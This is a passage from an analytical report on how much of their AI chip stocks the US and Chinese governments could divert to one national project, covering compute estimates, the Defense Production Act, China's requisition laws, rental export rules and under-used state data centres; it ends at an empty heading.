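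If the attack hits only the factories, the lab can end up with more compute than it would have had otherwise. It would go from 9.5% of the stock to 90% at once, an increase that would take almost three years at a growth rate of 2.25 times a year. A Chinese blockade of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, might therefore speed up the leading American lab for a while by provoking a takeover.

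These results depend heavily on the 90% figure, which is optimistic, especially for a country that has just been attacked. In the model's main comparison, the handover happens in the same month as the attack. An attacker would also go for the largest sites first, so most of the surviving chips would be in smaller clusters scattered across the country, which are the hardest to combine. Development also includes running AI assistants for the lab's own researchers, so some of the diverted chips would not be used for training.

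For China, the model starts with 14% of world compute and lets that fall to 9% by the time of the attack, on the assumption that the United States will by then have partly closed off imports, smuggling and rentals. The 14% comes from ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e, out of about 20 million worldwide. But the 2.8 million includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Beijing cannot commandeer. The rented amount is very uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 to 9 million H100e, with the low end more likely. The 1.8 million H100e inside China are already 9% of the world's total. Nine-tenths of that is 1.6 million, or 58% of the 2.8 million that Chinese companies can use.

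### An American project with every Nvidia chip

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, used two approaches to estimate the largest training run that the US government could mount by the end of 2027.

One method estimates compute from spending. At its peak, the Apollo programme took about 0.8% of American GDP, which would now be $244 billion a year. Three years of spending at that rate, with 80% going to hardware and chip performance per dollar improving 30% a year, would buy about 17 million H100e. Running for 100 days at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, these chips would perform 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP.

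The other method starts from Nvidia's sales. Berg and Ho project what American customers will buy, add the chips they already have, and arrive at 27 million H100e. They then suppose that a single project gets practically all of them, so the implied diversion fraction is close to 100%. The article says that these chips would perform around 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, yet its headline figure is 2 × 10^29. Redoing the calculation with the article's own assumptions supports the headline:

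| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 27 million H100e × 989 trillion FLOP per second | 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP per second |
| × 100 days (8.64 million seconds) | 2.3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| × 40% utilisation | 9.2 × 10^28 FLOP |
| × 2 for 8-bit arithmetic | 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP |

To reach 3 × 10^29, the same chips would need about 65% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. Berg and Ho do not explain the difference. The headline figure may be a midpoint between 1.2 × 10^29 and 3 × 10^29, which happens to be about the same number. Even 1.8 × 10^29 is a little high, because it assumes that 8-bit arithmetic gives its full twofold speed-up. With the 1.6-fold speed-up that NVIDIA measured, the total would be 1.5 × 10^29, more than 350 times the 4 × 10^26 FLOP that Berg and Ho give for Grok 3.

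The project also needs electricity, and Berg and Ho assume the hardest case, with every chip on one site. They calculate a demand of 7.4 gigawatts, which the 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity planned for 2027 could supply. They apply the 40% utilisation to power as well as to arithmetic, which seems wrong because a chip waiting for data still draws a good deal of electricity. Without that discount the demand would be 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice the planned capacity. A project of this size would probably have to spread over several sites and lose some efficiency.

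Berg and Ho also estimate the effect of consolidation alone. If the government built nothing extra and the project divided its chips between research and final runs as companies do now, the largest project would have four to five times as much compute as before. They think this would bring progress forward by about a year. The four- to fivefold increase implies that the leading company has 20% to 25% of the country's chips.

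Newer data suggest that the leading lab uses a smaller share of compute, so it would gain more from a takeover. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, the most of any lab. The world then had 12 to 16 million H100e in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If three-quarters of that was in the United States, a takeover would have given OpenAI five to seven times as much compute.

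The United States has probably reached Berg and Ho's figure of 27 million H100e a year early and without a national project. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide, three times as many as a year earlier. Even if that total only doubled in 2026, the American share would now be about 30 million, though this count includes Google's and Amazon's chips, which Berg and Ho left out.

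### China in the AI 2027 forecast

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) deals most directly with the Chinese state taking over the country's chips. It is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027. The strike model takes its growth in world compute from this forecast, so the two are not independent evidence.

Dean expected China to keep about 13% of the world's AI compute but to combine it in one national effort. By the end of 2027, 90% of that compute would go to developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. With 100 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in the world, China's effort would have about 12 million, compared with 15 to 20 million for the leading American company.

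The starting point is less clear, because the forecast gives the share of China's compute devoted to AGI in late 2024 as 20% in one passage and 40% in another. The lower figure fits better with Dean's estimate that China's AGI work uses 2% to 3% of world compute. China has 14% of world compute, and 20% of that is just under 3%, while 40% would be almost 6%. Starting from 20%, the forecast implies a four- to fivefold increase in the share of Chinese compute that goes to AGI.

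Dean's forecast of the stock has held up well so far. Dean forecast 18 million H100e worldwide for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI counts about 20 million. China's share is also close to the forecast, counting rented chips as Dean did. Dean expected China's own production to grow substantially, but it has lagged, so keeping that share will depend on imports. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had to rely on Chinese-made memory.

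China has hardly begun to unify its AI compute. ChinaTalk's estimate of demand includes nothing like a single national training effort. It divides training among five large companies, ten mid-sized labs, five state or military-linked bodies, and developers of video models and self-driving cars. Their combined demand of 128,000 H100e is less than 5% of the compute that Chinese companies can use. That percentage isn't directly comparable with Dean's, because his AGI category seems to include chatbots as well as training.

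The government's plans point towards sharing chips more widely. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* described a draft scheme for a national network of computing centres, mostly run by state telecoms companies. Scattered centres would be connected by 2028, which is too late for Dean's forecast even if the work stays on schedule. The $295 billion does not include spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and it isn't clear how their data centres would fit into the network. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, interprets China's new five-year plan as an attempt to get more output from the country's existing compute in response to export controls.

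A common network would make a later takeover easier, since the state would already control the scheduling. But creating the network would be a much smaller step than giving one lab 90% of the chips.

### Few owners and very large sites

A government can take over chips more easily when a few companies own them and when the chips are housed together in large numbers. Both conditions hold in the United States, where a handful of orders would cover most of the country's AI chips. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

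*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large systems. Companies' share of their combined performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Governments and universities now have so little that a state project would have to take its chips from companies. About three-quarters of the performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, so these shares are approximate.

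Sites have grown quickly. The largest system in that dataset, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips in March 2025. By the end of the year, according to Epoch AI, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had around 500,000 H100e for Anthropic, and xAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis together had 550,000. Chips on such a campus are mostly of one make and are already connected by fast links, so a government could redirect them without moving them. Seven campuses like Project Rainier would supply 3.5 million H100e.

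Ownership is only half the matter, because many owners rent their chips out. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as running Google's own models for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. The user figures therefore give a better idea of what a government would gain at each stage of a takeover. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI (now SpaceXAI) add up to 6.1 million H100e. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between development and serving users. If the other four did the same, and the United States had 12 million H100e in operation, the stages look like this:

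| What one project controls | H100e | Share of American compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's development work | 0.9 million | 7% |
| Everything OpenAI uses | 1.7 million | 15% |
| Development work of all five labs | 3.1 million | 26% |
| Everything the five labs use | 6.1 million | 51% |
| A 90% takeover | 10.8 million | 90% |

The shares are slightly too high, because some of the labs' chips are abroad. Merging the five labs and closing their products to the public would divert only about half of the stock. To reach 90%, a government would also have to take the chips used for online advertising and scientific computing, and those used by smaller AI companies and most cloud customers.

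China's chips are probably less concentrated. Dean estimated that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu owned about 9% of the world's compute at the end of 2024, which would be roughly two-thirds of what China used. Dean put most of the rest in other countries, especially Malaysia and Singapore. Counting the small companies that hold smuggled chips would make ownership look more scattered.

### What a takeover costs

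If a lab uses half of its compute to serve customers, turning them away doubles what it has for development. If it uses 37%, as in the strike model, its development compute grows to 1.6 times what it was. The most obvious drawback is the loss of those services, which around a billion people use in OpenAI's case alone, and of the income that pays for the chips. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on rented compute in 2025 and expected to spend about $50 billion in 2026. After a takeover, the state would have to find that money or stop paying the chips' owners.

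In China, turning away casual users would free little compute. ChinaTalk estimates that about 300 million of them need around 1,000 H100e, less than 1% of the compute that serves finished models. Business customers need about 50,000 H100e. Surveillance, military and industrial uses, which a government is unlikely to switch off, take perhaps 45,000, though ChinaTalk has the least confidence in that figure. Most of the gain from a Chinese takeover would have to come from chips that are not in steady use.

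A takeover would also bring in chips from several generations and several designers, and engineers would have to adapt their software to each kind. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* points out that a total in H100e doesn't reflect this extra work. Anthropic already uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, so one organisation can manage all three, though not necessarily in a single training run.

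Fast growth in compute makes older chips less of a problem. In Dean's forecast, only 18 million of the 100 million H100e at the end of 2027 date from before 2026, so a project that ignored the older chips would lose less than a fifth of the compute. Countries under export controls benefit less, because they cannot replace their old chips as quickly.

Migration also takes time. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, said in 2025 that new hardware took about three months to install, and later cut this to weeks. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in just over four months, which was exceptionally fast. If a government raises its share steadily to 90% over the first six months of a year-long project, the average diversion fraction over the year is 68%. A government could instead leave the chips where they are and take over only their working time, but the project would then have to train across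 distant sites.

The three models also differ in how much compute they leave for experiments. Developers use most of their compute for trial runs, tests of new methods and generating training data. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024, 12.3% of spending at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, another Chinese company. The final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

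Dean's breakdown for the leading company is very different, with 40% of all compute in 2024 going to training runs and only 4% to experiments. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since Dean's training figure includes large runs whose models were never released. Dean calls the breakdown a best guess, and the later evidence suggests that its figure for experiments is too low.

Berg and Ho's run occupies every chip for 100 days, or 27% of a year. None of the three companies spent that large a share of its compute on final runs, though MiniMax came close. If the 27 million H100e ran for a full year and final runs took 10% to 23% of the total, those runs would use 0.7 to 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP, compared with 1.8 × 10^29 in the 100-day calculation.

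A state could skip some experiments by copying methods that other developers have already tested. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Extra chips can't fully make up for the time experiments take, because each increase in scale tends to expose new faults. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. A government that seized the chips and immediately used all of them for its largest training run would be taking a considerable risk.

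The utilisation figures in the ledger cover only the share of peak speed that chips reach while training. None of the models separately deducts for idle time or faults.

| Factor | Strike model | Berg and Ho | Dean, for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock | China: 14% of world compute, falling to 9% | 27 million H100e in the United States by the end of 2027 | About 13 million H100e by the end of 2027 |
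| Diversion fraction | 90% | About 100%, implied | 90%, up from about 20% in 2024 |
| Sustained utilisation | Not estimated | 40% | 30% to 40%, for the leading American company |
| Distributed-training efficiency | Not estimated | Not estimated; assumes one site | Not estimated |

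## Legal and political limits on what a state can direct

A government that wanted 90% of its country's chips, the share in the strike model, would need either the owners' consent or a legal power to override them. Chinese law gives the state broader powers over private equipment than American law does, and Chinese companies are less able to refuse. But more than a third of the compute that Chinese companies use is in other countries, where Beijing cannot seize it, so China may end up with a smaller diversion fraction than the United States.

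### Priority orders in the United States

The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950 for the Korean War. Under Title I, the president can issue a priority order, which makes a company fill a government contract before it serves anyone else, or an allocation, which sets how materials, services and facilities are shared out. The threshold is low, because the president can use Title I wherever he or she "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

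The Congressional Research Service also describes a stricter test, which requires the president to find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot otherwise get enough of it without real hardship in the civilian market. Under the statute, this test applies only to controlling a material's general distribution in the civilian market. The president would have to meet it to ration AI chips across the economy, but not to order chip time from one cloud company.

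A priority order could work quickly. Federal regulations give a company 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject one, depending on the order's rating. A company that accepts has to put it ahead of other customers' orders, and the Defense Production Act protects the company from those customers' claims for damages. Wilful refusal is a crime, though the maximum penalty is only a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

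A company can object if the government wants something it doesn't already produce, according to Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum*. An AI lab might use this argument against an order for a new kind of model. The argument would be little help to Amazon or Microsoft, which already sell chip time. Since the labs rent most of their chips, the government could turn to their cloud providers instead.

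Priority orders for new chips might achieve even more, because the stock grows so fast. If a country's compute grows by a factor of 2.25 each year, the rate in the strike model, chips delivered during a year make up 56% of the stock at year's end. A government that claimed half of those deliveries would hold 28% of the country's compute without seizing existing machines. Such orders are also closer to the law's original purpose. According to an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, Congress designed the compulsion powers for steel mills and tank factories, and they fit disputes about AI models awkwardly.

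The DPA does not let the government take the chips themselves. The original act had a title for requisitioning property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Two other laws still let the president take possession of a plant whose owner refuses a military order, one of them only when the country is at war or close to it. Congress wrote both for factories that supply the armed forces, and it is unclear whether a court would apply them to a data centre.

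Even the powers in Title I are temporary. They were due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date to 11 December. The stopgap funding act that became law in early September also runs until then, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, so the powers appear to end on that date unless Congress acts again. Congress has let them lapse before, in October and November 2025 and from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the Gulf War.

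A bill to renew the act until 2031 would allow priority orders only in a declared emergency or disaster. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0. The change would do little to stop a determined president, who can declare a national emergency, but it would make secrecy harder because the declaration has to be published.

### Compensation and secrecy

The US government needs legal authority to take private property, and the Fifth Amendment to the Constitution requires it to pay just compensation. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Compensation for a temporary takeover can cover lost customers as well as rent, as the Court held in a 1949 case about a laundry that the Army had used during the Second World War. An AI lab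 whose users left during a takeover could make a similar claim.

A recent rental deal gives a rough idea of what a takeover would cost. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or about $32,000 per H100e over the whole contract. At that price, 90% of the 12 million H100e that the United States may have had in operation at the end of 2025 would cost about $70 billion a year if the contract runs for five years, or about $115 billion a year if it runs for three. The Defense Department requested $30.4 billion for all DPA programmes in fiscal year 2027, so Congress could end a long takeover by refusing to pay for it.

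A classified order for the chips in one data centre could probably stay secret for months, since the Defense Department places roughly 300,000 priority orders a year and few attract attention. An order for half of a cloud company's chips could not be hidden that long because thousands of customers would lose capacity at once.

The government can also reach unpublished understandings with AI companies. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system for AI models. In October, the Trump administration had still not released the system's text. A quiet agreement with a willing lab would be much harder to detect than a forced transfer.

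### The threats of 2026

American officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act against one AI company in 2026 and reportedly considered using it against Nvidia. Neither episode led to an order, and neither was about taking chips.

In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make Anthropic give up its limits on military use of its Claude models, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth's Anthropic Threat* (2026). Anthropic wanted to exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had not passed the act to help officials "extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Warren is about to become chair of the Senate Banking Committee, which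 oversees the DPA.

On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key designation, while an appeals court upheld another. They also report that in June the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on two of the company's models and lifted them 18 days later. These measures could badly hurt a company, but they don't give the government any compute.

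Cook (2026), in *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*, relays a *Washington Post* report that Hegseth and other officials discussed using the Defense Production Act (DPA) to pressure Nvidia's board into reinstating Jensen Huang. The Pentagon says the discussions never happened. One unnamed official told the newspaper that the law could make Nvidia shift more production to military projects. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute thought the law did not support tying up Nvidia in government contracts and that export controls would work better, according to The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board*.

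Whatever officials discussed, personal pressure was enough to change the board's decision. The board said on 17 November that it did not intend to bring Huang back, but by 23 November it had changed its mind after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed its directors, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, had already promised in October to use export controls and other tools against AI companies that did not cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. An administration that controls a company's exports and buys its products can exert considerable influence without seizing anything. It is much less certain that this would persuade a company to hand over most of its compute for a year.

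### How likely an American project is

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. They assumed that the system would first appear in the United States, by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government acquired the finished model and decided when training started and stopped.

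The average answer was 34%, but the participants were very unsure, and their 90% ranges averaged 11% to 61%. The experts gave 40% and the forecasters 28%. The total splits into five scenarios:

| Who builds the system | Probability |
|---|---|
| A consortium of labs under government leadership | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A company that the government nationalises partway through | 4% |
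| A company under legal compulsion | 3% |

Coercion accounts for only 7 of the 34 points. Participants thought the government would prefer methods that let it draw on private talent. They also thought the government might act too slowly, since no dramatic event would mark the moment when AI began to speed up research tenfold.

Eleven people in a three-hour workshop cannot settle the question, and discussion hardly changed their estimates. The organisers had given them 35 past American innovations for comparison. The government led 23% of the earlier AI developments but 78% of the megaprojects, so the answer depends heavily on which group AI belongs to. The forecast on the site Metaculus was a 13% chance of a government project, for a somewhat different kind of advanced AI.

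A government-led project could also leave much of the country's compute outside its control. A contract with OpenAI alone would cover at most about 15% of American compute, and a consortium of the five largest labs would cover between 26% and 51%, depending on whether they stopped serving customers. None of the workshop's scenarios involves one project taking 90% of American compute.

### China's requisition laws

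China's National Defence Mobilisation Law, which took effect in 2010, gives the state a requisition power like the one Congress let expire in 1953. Once the state has decided to mobilise, governments from county level upwards may requisition civilian resources if state reserves cannot meet the need in time. Article 54 defines these resources as facilities, equipment, sites and other materials that organisations or individuals own or use for production, services or daily life. AI chips fit this definition easily. The exemptions cover household necessities and welfare institutions, but not data centres. The government must later return the property and compensate the owner for direct economic losses, which is probably less than an American owner could claim.

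The law applies when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is threatened. Normally the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on mobilisation and the president issues the order. If the threat is direct and needs an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can act before the committee decides, reporting to it at the same time. None of these bodies is likely to resist the Communist Party's leaders, and a company could hardly expect a court to stop them.

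The greater obstacle is that mobilisation is drastic and conspicuous, and other governments would probably read it as preparation for war. Local officials also carry out much of the requisitioning, and they have their own interests. In February 2020, during the first Covid-19 outbreak, the city of Dali used emergency powers to requisition a shipment of masks on its way to Chongqing, and had to return them after a public outcry. A city that had spent heavily on AI chips might be just as reluctant to send their output elsewhere.

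The National Intelligence Law of 2017 offers more secrecy but narrower powers. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep its secrets. Article 17 lets intelligence officers requisition vehicles, communications equipment, sites and buildings, provided they return them promptly, pay for their use and compensate any losses. Officers could perhaps use a data centre for a short time, since it is a building. But the article doesn't mention computing equipment, and because it requires prompt return, it is a poor basis for months of training on most of a country's chips.

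### State-owned firms and purchase guidance

Beijing would often not need either law. The state controls China Telecom, China Mobile and China Unicom, which run large cloud businesses as well as telephone networks, and the Communist Party chooses their senior executives. These companies could act on an instruction within days, without any public order. Resistance would come mainly from their customers and from managers with revenue targets.

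Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are private companies, but they depend on the state for licences and favour. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received a board seat. The stake does not entitle the state to the company's chips, but it gives officials a direct way to make their wishes known.

Beijing's guidance on which chips to buy is the clearest evidence that it can direct private companies' compute. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market. Two months later Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that sites less than 30% complete had to remove foreign ones. Officials did not publish either instruction, but journalists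 learned of both.

The guidance also leaves state data centres, which are the easiest for a state project to commandeer, with chips that are mostly weaker than Nvidia's. The best chips stay with private companies, including the many holders of smuggled chips, who have good reason not to declare them. On the other hand, a government that decides what everyone buys can make the hardware more uniform, which would make it easier to combine later.

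Buyers' caution has probably also kept the stock smaller. According to Lau and colleagues, the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped. If most were H200s, they would have increased the 1.8 million H100e inside China by almost half. According to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI*, American conditions delayed the shipments, and Beijing was reportedly reluctant to buy.

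The US also limits how licensed chips can be used. Its rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires a Chinese buyer to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The Chinese government could ignore these conditions and pool the chips, but the US would then have good reason to stop further sales.

### Compute that Chinese companies rent abroad

Beijing's power over rented compute is indirect. It can order ByteDance, a Chinese company, to use its rented chips for a national project, but it cannot order a Malaysian data centre to keep them running. Until November 2026 this limit mattered little, because American rules restricted where chips went but not who used them remotely. The Carnegie Endowment reported in May that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres, and that Chinese customers had reserved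 much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years.

Nobody knows how much US compute China rents. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, Cassia King calculates an upper bound by starting with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not rent out chips leaves about 16 million. Subtracting what American labs use leaves 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers reduces that to about 9 million. China could be renting that much only if no one else rented any of it. The lower bound of 670,000 H100e is the total of the deals that journalists and companies have reported.

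On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued a rule restricting this kind of rental. It took effect four days later. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that share workloads count together. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). In 100 days at 40% of peak speed, that many chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the EU's threshold. Tencent's Japanese contract is about 50 times the limit.

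The rule also covers chips already in place. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

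The rule may not last. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not subject to its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it thought it needed legislation. BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign of disagreement within the government. A court might therefore strike the rule down. Congress could make such a ruling irrelevant by passing its own restrictions. Members of both parties want to attach chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban remote access to the most advanced chips.

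Host countries and suppliers can also tighten access. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. That month, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. President Trump has threatened "tremendous penalties" for American companies that build data centres abroad, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026).

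The Straits Times reported in December that the new restrictions had largely cut off Chinese labs from newer chips. That may be premature for rented compute, because existing providers still have time to apply for licences. But depending on rented chips would be risky for a secret or hostile Chinese project, since the operators can see who their customers are and Washington can pressure the operators.

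### Does a stronger state divert more?

The common assumption that China could divert a larger share of its compute than the United States is probably right for chips inside China in a declared emergency. The Chinese government has an explicit power to requisition equipment, pays less compensation and faces no hostile legislature. An American president would have to rely on priority orders under a law that keeps expiring.

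The comparison changes when the stock includes rented chips, which make up about a million of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e. If foreign operators cut off all the rented chips, Beijing could divert at most 64% of the total, even if it took every chip at home. That ceiling is 73% with King's lower bound for rentals and 17% with the upper bound. An American project that controlled everything the five largest labs use would have 51% of US compute. To match that share of 2.8 million, Beijing would have to take almost 80% of the chips inside China, including many from small holders and some that their owners have hidden.

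American compute also probably has fewer owners than Chinese compute, so the US government could gather a large share of it through contracts alone. Beijing has had the power to consolidate its compute for years but has not done so, which suggests that it values the chips' present uses or does not see a single national project as urgent. A crisis might lead it to consolidate.

Excluding rented chips from the stock raises China's diversion fraction without giving Beijing any more chips. Estimates for the two countries are therefore comparable only if they treat foreign chips the same way.

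| Barrier or power | Country | Effect on the diversion fraction |
|---|---|---|
| No general power to requisition chips | United States | Lowers it |
| Priority orders for chip time and new chips | United States | Raise it, while the DPA is in force |
| Compensation and the need for funds from Congress | United States | Lower it, especially for long projects |
| Lawsuits and opposition in Congress | United States | Lower it |
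| A few large owners and labs | United States | Raise it |
| Requisition under the mobilisation law | China | Raises it, but only after a drastic and visible step |
| State-owned telecoms and cloud firms | China | Raise it, mainly for weaker chips |
| Purchase guidance | China | Unclear: fewer Nvidia chips, but more uniform hardware |
| Local governments' own interests | China | Lower it |
| Small and undeclared holdings of smuggled chips | China | Lower it |
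| Limits on remote access abroad | China | Lower it if the stock includes rented chips |
| Need for secrecy | Both | Lowers it |

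## China's under-used state-backed data centres

Since about 2022, Chinese local governments and state companies have built a large number of computing centres, many of which struggled to find customers. Because the state already owns the chips, officials could reassign them to a state project without a requisition order, and few users would complain. But some of the problems that kept customers away would also slow down a training run.

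### Who paid, and for what

The boom began when the central government launched Eastern Data, Western Computing, a project that steers data centres serving customers in the east to western regions, where energy is cheaper. Reuters reviewed procurement documents and found that state investment in such centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024 (Malay Mail, 2025). Another 12.4 billion followed in roughly the first half of 2025, mostly in Xinjiang.

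These sums come to about $5.5 billion. At $50,000 per chip, the price an appliance maker paid for smuggled H100s, that would buy about 110,000 H100s if none of it were spent on buildings or networks. The true total is probably higher, because the documents leave out the earliest projects. Strider and SCSP's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025) describes a centre in Chengdu that two state-owned firms and Huawei set up in 2022 for about $1.5 billion.

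Counts of the centres vary with the definition. An official at a government think tank said the industry ministry had licensed at least 7,000 computing centres, a number that seems to include ordinary data centres. Strider and SCSP counted only Chinese-owned AI centres and found 207, of which 106 were operating by early 2025. Private companies own some of these.

Many of China's local data centres are tiny. Chinese statistics give capacity in petaFLOPS (10^15 FLOP per second), and one petaFLOPS is roughly one H100e. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, describes the typical small local centre as having a few hundred petaFLOPS at most. A platform in the city of Wuxi pools 20 centres with a total of 3,555 petaFLOPS, an average of about 180 H100e each.

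### What 1,882 exaflops means

In April 2026 Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry, said that China's "intelligent computing" capacity had reached 1,882 exaflops (1 exaflops is 1,000 petaFLOPS) at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). A *South China Morning Post* article, also available in The Star as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), noted that this was more than 6,000 times China's total on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and that some experts saw signs of a "dark pool" of compute.

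Most of the gap comes from the units and from what each total includes. The Top500 uses speeds that machines reached in a test with 64-bit numbers, while the Chinese total adds up the rated speeds of AI chips, almost certainly in 16-bit arithmetic. Zhang's published remarks don't specify the number format, but other totals in the official series are marked as 16-bit. CAICT gives 788 exaflops for June 2025, and UDN's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) gives 2,185 for June 2026.

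The *South China Morning Post* estimated that 1,882 exaflops would be between 120 and 230 by the Top500 standard, a reduction of about 8 to 16 times. That lowers the ratio from 6,000 to between 400 and 700. The remaining gap is unsurprising because the Top500 mostly leaves out commercial AI data centres and Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their best machines.

Developers don't train AI models in 64-bit arithmetic, however, so the smaller figure understates what the chips could do for training. The larger figure, 1,882 exaflops, is about 1.9 million H100e. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the official total for the end of 2025 as 1,590 exaflops, or about 1.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk estimated that the chips inside China at about that time amounted to 1.8 million H100e. The comparison is rough, since owners of smuggled chips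 may not report them and the official count may include weak chips that ChinaTalk ignored. Still, the official total gives no reason to think that China has a large pool of AI chips that outside analysts have missed.

Number formats also distort comparisons with China's own targets. The government's target for 2025 was 105 exaflops of AI compute. Strider and SCSP treat this as a 32-bit figure, equal to about 210 exaflops in 16-bit. On that reading, the 788 exaflops (16-bit) of June 2025 was less than four times the target, whereas dividing the raw numbers gives more than seven.

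Running at full speed for 100 days, 1,882 exaflops of computing capacity would deliver 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, about 40 times the compute used to train Grok 3. No project could obtain all of this capacity. The total includes private companies' chips as well as the state's, and officials have not published the split.

### What the idle figures measured

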